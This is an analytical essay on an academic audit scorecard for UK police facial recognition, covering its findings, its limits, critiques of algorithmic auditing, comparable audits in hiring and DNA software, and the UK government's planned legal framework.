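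Improving the software in a laboratory would not answer questions about how the technology affects policing. The centre asked whether officers might use accurate software disproportionately on people of colour and so make over-policing worse. Dadge asked more practical questions, such as whether someone may refuse to walk past a camera or ask the police to check fingerprints instead.

An accuracy result also applies only to the software tested. The 2023 result for retrospective searches was reassuring, but the same laboratory found statistically significant differences in error rates by race, gender and age in the Cognitec tool on the Police National Database, according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*.

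### How much the three failures prove

A single verdict of "fail" covers findings with very different legal weight.

| Finding | Deployment | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Too much discretion over watchlists and locations | South Wales, live | Breach found by the Court of Appeal |
| Inadequate data protection assessment | South Wales, live | Breach found by the Court of Appeal |
| No proper investigation of possible bias | South Wales, live | Breach found by the Court of Appeal |
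| Cameras at a peaceful protest | South Wales, live | Effect on freedom of assembly left undecided |
| Bias test kept private | Metropolitan Police, live | Failure to show compliance |
| No demographic record of stops and arrests | Metropolitan Police, live | Failure to show compliance |
| Photographs of people never convicted | South Wales, phone app | Unlawful in the auditor's judgement |
| No independent rights or data protection experts on the ethics body | South Wales | Falls short of an ethical standard |

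The audit relied largely on what the police had published, so its most secure findings are those that a force failed to show compliance. A reader can check whether a force has released a bias test. It is much harder to determine whether the force discriminated, and the missing documents do not establish that it did or did not.

The choice of cases also limits what can be learned about the scorecard. It did at least flag the live trials in South Wales, which the courts had found unlawful. But Radiya-Dixit had used court rulings to write the standards, so those trials were almost bound to fail the legal questions. A stronger test would have included a deployment that independent experts already considered well run. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether a good deployment would pass.

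Two of the three deployments came from the same force, and none tested retrospective facial recognition, even though the scorecard is meant to cover it. All three were trials, when a force's policies are likely to be least developed, so the results are a poor guide to how forces behaved once facial recognition became routine. Their being trials is a limited excuse for the police, who were scanning real people and making real arrests. The Court of Appeal held that the novelty of the technology did not alter the need for any interference with privacy to be in accordance with the law.

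### Could any deployment pass?

At the launch, an audience member asked for an example of a deployment that could pass the audit, and a disagreement followed over whether any could. Radiya-Dixit thought a pass was possible in principle but did not offer an example. She warned that even a pass would not account for some risks. For example, British success might encourage exports of the technology to countries with fewer safeguards.

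Sampson wanted attainable standards because he saw the technology as valuable. He thought facial recognition could be the biggest advance in some areas of policing since DNA profiling. He argued that people who could use such tools to search for their own missing children would expect the police to do the same, and that forces might soon have to explain why they had not. On this view, an audit that nobody can pass may discourage uses that would help people.

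Sampson also complained that critics still confronted the police with statistics four or five years old, which in technological terms was "the Pleistocene era". But he agreed with Radiya-Dixit that removing bias from an algorithm does not stop people from using it in a biased way, which limits this defence.

South Wales Police replied that it had improved. It had resumed live trials in March 2022 to test changes made in response to *Bridges*, and Assistant Chief Constable Mark Travis said the legal challenge had helped the force ensure its use of the technology was "responsible, proportionate and fair". The force added, in Police Professional's *South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology*, that the technology had never led to an unlawful arrest in South Wales. That record is relevant, but a count of unlawful arrests does not include innocent people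 whom officers stop, question and release.

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy accepted that police use of facial recognition had improved but said more work was needed. It is hard to judge the improvement from these cases because all three trials had ended at least seven months before the audit came out. Scoring a permanent deployment run under the revised policies, using the force's unpublished records, would have tested both Travis's claim and Sampson's worry that the standards were out of reach.

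## Who has used the audit, and whether audits of this kind change practice

British police have expanded their use of facial recognition since the audit. South Wales Police and Gwent Police now use a phone app like the one whose trial failed the audit, according to *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework*, a briefing from the technology trade association techUK. The government has also invested £11 million to triple the number of vans available for live facial recognition, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Radiya-Dixit's findings did not persuade the police to stop. They could still have changed how officers use the technology or how other researchers audit AI, but there is little evidence of either.

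Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed 13 works citing the 2023 paper by April 2026. That is a modest number after nearly three years, although campaigners, lawyers and police officers could use the audit without writing a paper. Nobody appears to have published a second audit with the scorecard, though someone may have used it privately, as Radiya-Dixit encouraged police forces to do.

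No one has done a second audit, so it is unclear whether two people scoring the same deployment would agree. They would probably agree on whether a force had published a bias test but might well disagree on whether its human rights assessment was "adequate".

### Matching an audit to its purpose

Radiya-Dixit later contributed to *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organisation in Washington. The report cites the police audit paper only for the point that auditing usually implies some independent analysis, but it also helps clarify what the scorecard is useful for.

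Bogen complains that people use "audit", "impact assessment" and "red-teaming" (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) interchangeably, without saying what they want from the exercise. They may want to discover risks, judge whether safeguards are adequate, inform the public or make an organisation change its behaviour. An exercise that suits one of these goals may be useless for another.

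Bogen sorts assessments by how independent the assessor is and by how narrow the questions are. The report describes four levels of scope:

| Scope | What the assessor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Looks for harms without a fixed list | Interviewing communities that a system may affect |
| Structured | Works through a fixed list of harms | Checking a system against a list of human rights |
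| Focused | Studies one harm in depth, or checks procedures against a requirement | Investigating a system's effect on elections |
| Specific | Measures one thing against a defined benchmark | Comparing error rates, as in *Gender Shades* |

Narrow questions make an audit's results easier to act on, because everyone can see whether a system has failed. Bogen recommends asking broad questions as well, since they can reveal harms that nobody had thought to measure, and warns against sacrificing them for specificity.

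On this scheme, the police audit is highly independent and mostly structured, with some very specific questions. That suits gathering evidence for a court case or a campaign. It is less suited to discovering new kinds of harm, since an auditor with a fixed list can easily miss whatever the list omits. Bogen draws on separate work by Radiya-Dixit for one remedy, which is to let the social and historical background of a harm guide the choice of methods.

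Bogen also advises assessors to decide what result would worry them before they run a test, so that nobody can explain away a bad result afterwards. For a scorecard, this means stating in advance which failures, or how many, should stop a deployment.

Independent auditors usually get less access. Bogen describes a compromise in which academics audited the hiring company pymetrics. The company paid their university through a research grant before it saw the results. The researchers published the contract and the audit protocol, and the company could not edit the findings except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticised the apparent conflict of interest. A similar agreement with the Metropolitan Police might have let Radiya-Dixit read the force's unpublished bias test.

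### AI Now's case against relying on audits

In 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, gave the police audit its most generous mention and also a serious challenge. It listed Radiya-Dixit's report with *Gender Shades* and the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of predictive software as outside audits that were "pivotal in galvanizing advocacy". In support, it cited Raji and Buolamwini's study of how companies responded to *Gender Shades*, but that study came out three years before the police audit, so it is no evidence that the police audit galvanised anyone. AI Now also described the report as an audit of London's system, although two of the three deployments were in South Wales.

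AI Now challenges the use of audits as governments' main way of regulating AI. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to undergo audits, and several American bills proposed something similar. Companies have welcomed this approach and built their own auditing tools. AI Now thinks they like it because an audit requirement makes a company examine and document its system without forbidding anything. A wealthy company can treat that work as a routine business expense.

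The standards are also unclear. The Digital Services Act refers to "systemic risks", a term broad enough that a company or its hired auditor can choose to examine the least threatening harms. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never take on an audit of Facebook because its harms were too diffuse for any simple template.

AI Now does not think sociotechnical audits solve these problems. It welcomes their attention to real conditions of use, but says such audits have "failed to make the leap from theory to practice". Their benchmarks tend to be vague, and the work falls on researchers and on the communities that AI harms, who have the fewest resources. Consulting those communities can make matters worse if a company then uses their participation to legitimise a system they had no power to stop. AI Now also argues that the focus on audits distracts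 from structural remedies, and quotes Sean McDonald and Ben Gansky's question of whether a system would be just even if it executed its task perfectly.

AI Now prefers clear prohibitions and inspections by regulators checking for a particular violation. The Australian competition regulator, for example, examined the travel website Trivago's algorithms as part of an enforcement case. AI Now also sees promise in "governance audits", which make a company document how it designs, manages and oversees its algorithms.

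The criticism of vagueness mostly does not apply to the police scorecard, which includes clear questions such as whether an ethics committee has a human rights expert. Parliament and the courts have also settled many of the standards, so the auditor does not have to invent a definition of harm. The auditor must still use judgement to apply a few terms, such as "adequate". The scorecard looks rather like the governance audit that AI Now recommends, but applied to a police force instead of a company.

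AI Now's argument about who does the auditing is stronger. Radiya-Dixit's audit took about a year and covered three deployments, while England and Wales have more than 40 police forces. Volunteers and academics cannot keep reviewing all of them, especially as software and policies change.

The worry that audits distract from structural change applies less here, because Radiya-Dixit and Neff also supported a ban on police use of facial recognition in public spaces. But they cannot control how others use the scorecard, and a police force that passed it could cite the result as a reason to expand its use of the technology.

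### Whether a ban follows

Three failed trials at two forces are weak grounds for a general ban, especially since several of the faults had simpler remedies. South Wales Police could tighten its policies and delete photographs of people who had not been convicted. Parliament could fill the gap in the law with an Act that permits some uses and prohibits others.

The case for a ban needs a further premise, such as that scanning crowds of people whom nobody suspects is wrong whatever the safeguards. The civil liberties group Statewatch takes a position close to this in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, which calls for prohibition in most cases and tight restrictions on the rest. This view does not depend on an audit, since someone who holds it would still object to a deployment with a perfect score.

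The other possible premise is a practical one, that the police have repeatedly failed to adopt adequate safeguards, so Parliament should stop them using facial recognition until they do. The audit helps this argument, particularly because the phone app trial began after the court in *Bridges* had warned the same force about its live system. It supports a suspension with conditions better than a permanent ban. A suspension would also fit Radiya-Dixit's view that a deployment could, in principle, pass the audit.

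Anyone making such an argument has to consider what the police would lose, which the audit was not designed to measure. The Home Office reports that fixed live cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including arrests of people wanted for rape and kidnap. It also says crime fell by 10.5% there from the previous year. The arrests are decent evidence of a benefit, although the police might have caught some of those people anyway. The fall in crime is much weaker evidence, because without a comparison area nobody can tell how much of it the cameras caused.

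The government's own examples also show why accurate recognition can still be controversial. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The software may have identified all 86 correctly, but officers made no such arrest in 79 cases (92%). People will disagree about whether these checks are worthwhile or excessive, and neither an accuracy test nor three failed trials can settle that disagreement.

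### An audit of hiring in Barcelona

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), an audit of recruitment, is among the works that cite Radiya-Dixit and Neff. It examined how Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches jobseekers with employers. The data covered September 2017 to September 2022 and contained about 497,000 records, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

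Galdón-Clavell divided the process into seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. TalentClue returns a set of matching profiles.
6. The analyst reviews them and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and makes the final decision.

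TalentClue's logic operates only at the fourth and fifth stages, so an audit of the platform alone could miss unfairness in the analyst's keywords or choice of candidates.

To compare groups, Galdón-Clavell divided each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. American employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact, though Spanish and EU law have no equivalent threshold. Across the whole process, outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable. But when the agency shortlisted people for jobs with mid-range salaries, the ratio for women was 0.786. For women aged 46 to 55 it was 0.77. Non-binary candidates had a ratio of 0.295, though this was based on a sample of only 285.

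If women do worse than men in one salary band but equally well overall, they must either do better in another band or apply more often for jobs that shortlist a larger share of applicants. The ratio of 0.786 is so close to the 0.80 benchmark that the data may not establish whether the true ratio is below it, even though they do show a difference between women and men.

Candidates aged 55 and over were missing entirely, although they made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. This looks more like the result of an exclusion rule or a fault in the records than of a series of unfavourable decisions. The overall gap between men and women in shortlisting also shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an auditor who examined only one year could have reached a very different conclusion depending on the year.

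Galdón-Clavell uses this change to argue for continuous monitoring. The argument is reasonable, but Galdón-Clavell's firm, Eticas, conducts audits and so has an interest in persuading organisations that they need more.

Even with internal records, the auditors could not see TalentClue's matching rules, which were secret from the agency too. Analysts did not record why they rejected people, and 24% of the records lacked information on gender. The funding terms also restricted the audit to bias and fairness. Galdón-Clavell could measure outcomes in far more detail than Radiya-Dixit could, but made no comparable assessment of governance or privacy.

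The paper credits Radiya-Dixit and Neff with demonstrating that police systems may satisfy technical criteria while failing broader requirements. The three cases do not quite demonstrate this. Neither force's live trials had an adequate public test for bias, so an outside auditor could not confirm that the software met the technical criteria. The phone app is a more plausible example because of the National Physical Laboratory's accuracy results, but those came out after the audit. Good software can be part of a bad deployment, but these cases are better evidence that a deployment can fail while its technical quality remains unknown.

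### Passing a weak audit

An audit requirement can also do harm if almost anyone can satisfy it. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in software that American crime laboratories use to analyse complex DNA samples, often mixtures from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA evidence if a suspect contributed to the sample, divided by its probability if someone else did instead. The result depends partly on the analyst's judgement, including an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample.

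Before using the software in casework, a laboratory must test it and work out which kinds of sample it can handle. A 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets requirements for these tests, which Jin and colleagues treat as audits. They compared five published test reports with the standard's formal requirements and with the goals its developers had described. All five could count as compliant but fell short of those goals.

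For example, the developers wanted laboratories to restrict their use of the software in light of its failures. The laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such restrictions. The developers also wanted tests of the wider system, including the people using it, but the laboratories mainly measured the software's performance. Jin and colleagues blame wording that told laboratories to "address" a problem or "consider" it, which a laboratory can do without testing for it.

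Judges in two federal cases excluded DNA results because the samples lay outside the range the laboratory had tested. Such a decision is harder when a laboratory sets no clear limits. In another case, the court counted the software's compliance with published standards in favour of admitting its results. A weak audit can thus lend credibility to evidence without properly examining it, a form of what critics call audit-washing.

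New York City's law on automated hiring tools has raised similar doubts. It requires yearly bias audits, but Wright and colleagues, cited by Galdón-Clavell, found that only 5% of the employers studied had posted one. Of the published audits, 96% reported passing ratios. Most of the tools may have been fair, but employers had considerable discretion over whether the law covered their software, as Jin and colleagues note, so those with bad results may not have published them.

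Both examples support AI Now's warning about vague standards. To address this problem, Jin and colleagues recommend that standards state who must do what and set a minimum amount of testing. They also want people other than the intended users to help write the standards, since users tend to ask for flexibility. Anyone turning the police scorecard into an official requirement would need to follow this advice, because a force assessing itself might award full marks for merely having "considered" bias, which an independent critic can mark down.

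### Official audits and the planned law

The Information Commissioner's Office audited police use of facial recognition in 2025 and 2026. The forces accepted its recommendations, which is better evidence of influence than anyone has produced for Radiya-Dixit's audit. However, some of the recommendations may have been minor, and the forces may not have carried out all of them.

Unlike an academic, the regulator can enforce data protection law and usually gets access to internal documents and staff in an agreed audit. But data protection covers only part of the scorecard, which also includes questions about equality, protest and the independence of ethics committees.

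The Information Commissioner's Office also takes a different position on the technology. Its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supports responsible police use if it is lawful, proportionate, transparent and subject to effective safeguards. Radiya-Dixit would probably accept those conditions as a test, but she found that three deployments did not meet them.

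The statutory framework the government announced on 4 November 2026 would go further than these audits. The table compares the Home Office announcement with the scorecard's four parts.

| Part of the scorecard | Government's plan | Main gap in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | Police may use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be present; a code of practice will set further rules | How to judge whether a use is proportionate |
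| Technical reliability | Independent tests for bias by age, gender and race | Whether the tests must match the settings police use |
| Human decisions | No specific rule | Training, review of alerts and redress |
| Expertise and oversight | An independent watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force | Its resources and the role of local consultation |

The injunction is the most important addition, because it could stop a deployment. The rule about wanted people may achieve less than it seems to, because police in a busy city centre could nearly always believe that somebody on a long watchlist might walk past. The rule's effect will depend largely on how strong their grounds for that belief have to be.

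The announcement quotes Neil Basu, a former head of Counter Terrorism Policing, who is reassured by having "a real police officer making the final decision". The AI Now Institute warns that such human review is typically superficial, and the scorecard includes a question about whether it is reliable.

The plan's overlap with the scorecard does not mean that the audit led to the plan. Neither the announcement nor the commissioner's statement on it mentions the audit. The Home Office instead cites a consultation that ran from December 2025 to February 2026, a survey of 3,920 adults, and discussions with campaigners, academics, regulators and the police. *Bridges* had also exposed several of the same weaknesses two years before Radiya-Dixit published her report. She and Neff may have added to the pressure for legislation, but nobody has shown how much.

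The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *BSCC Response to Home Office Consultation* called the existing rules overly complex and difficult to interpret. Webster, the Commissioner, later said he was pleased that the new body would have compliance powers. He also wants it to be able to audit and inspect, and asked whether it would have enough money and specialist expertise. Without them, it might have to rely on campaigners and academics to find the deployments that need investigating.

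Webster also asked which safeguards Parliament would write into the Act and which it would leave to the code of practice. The government will consult the new regulator as it develops the code, so the wording will be an early test of the regulator's independence. A duty to test the software at the settings officers use, and to publish the results, would give an auditor something to check, while a duty to "consider" bias would repeat the mistake in the DNA standard. Webster expects the details in the Police Reform Bill.
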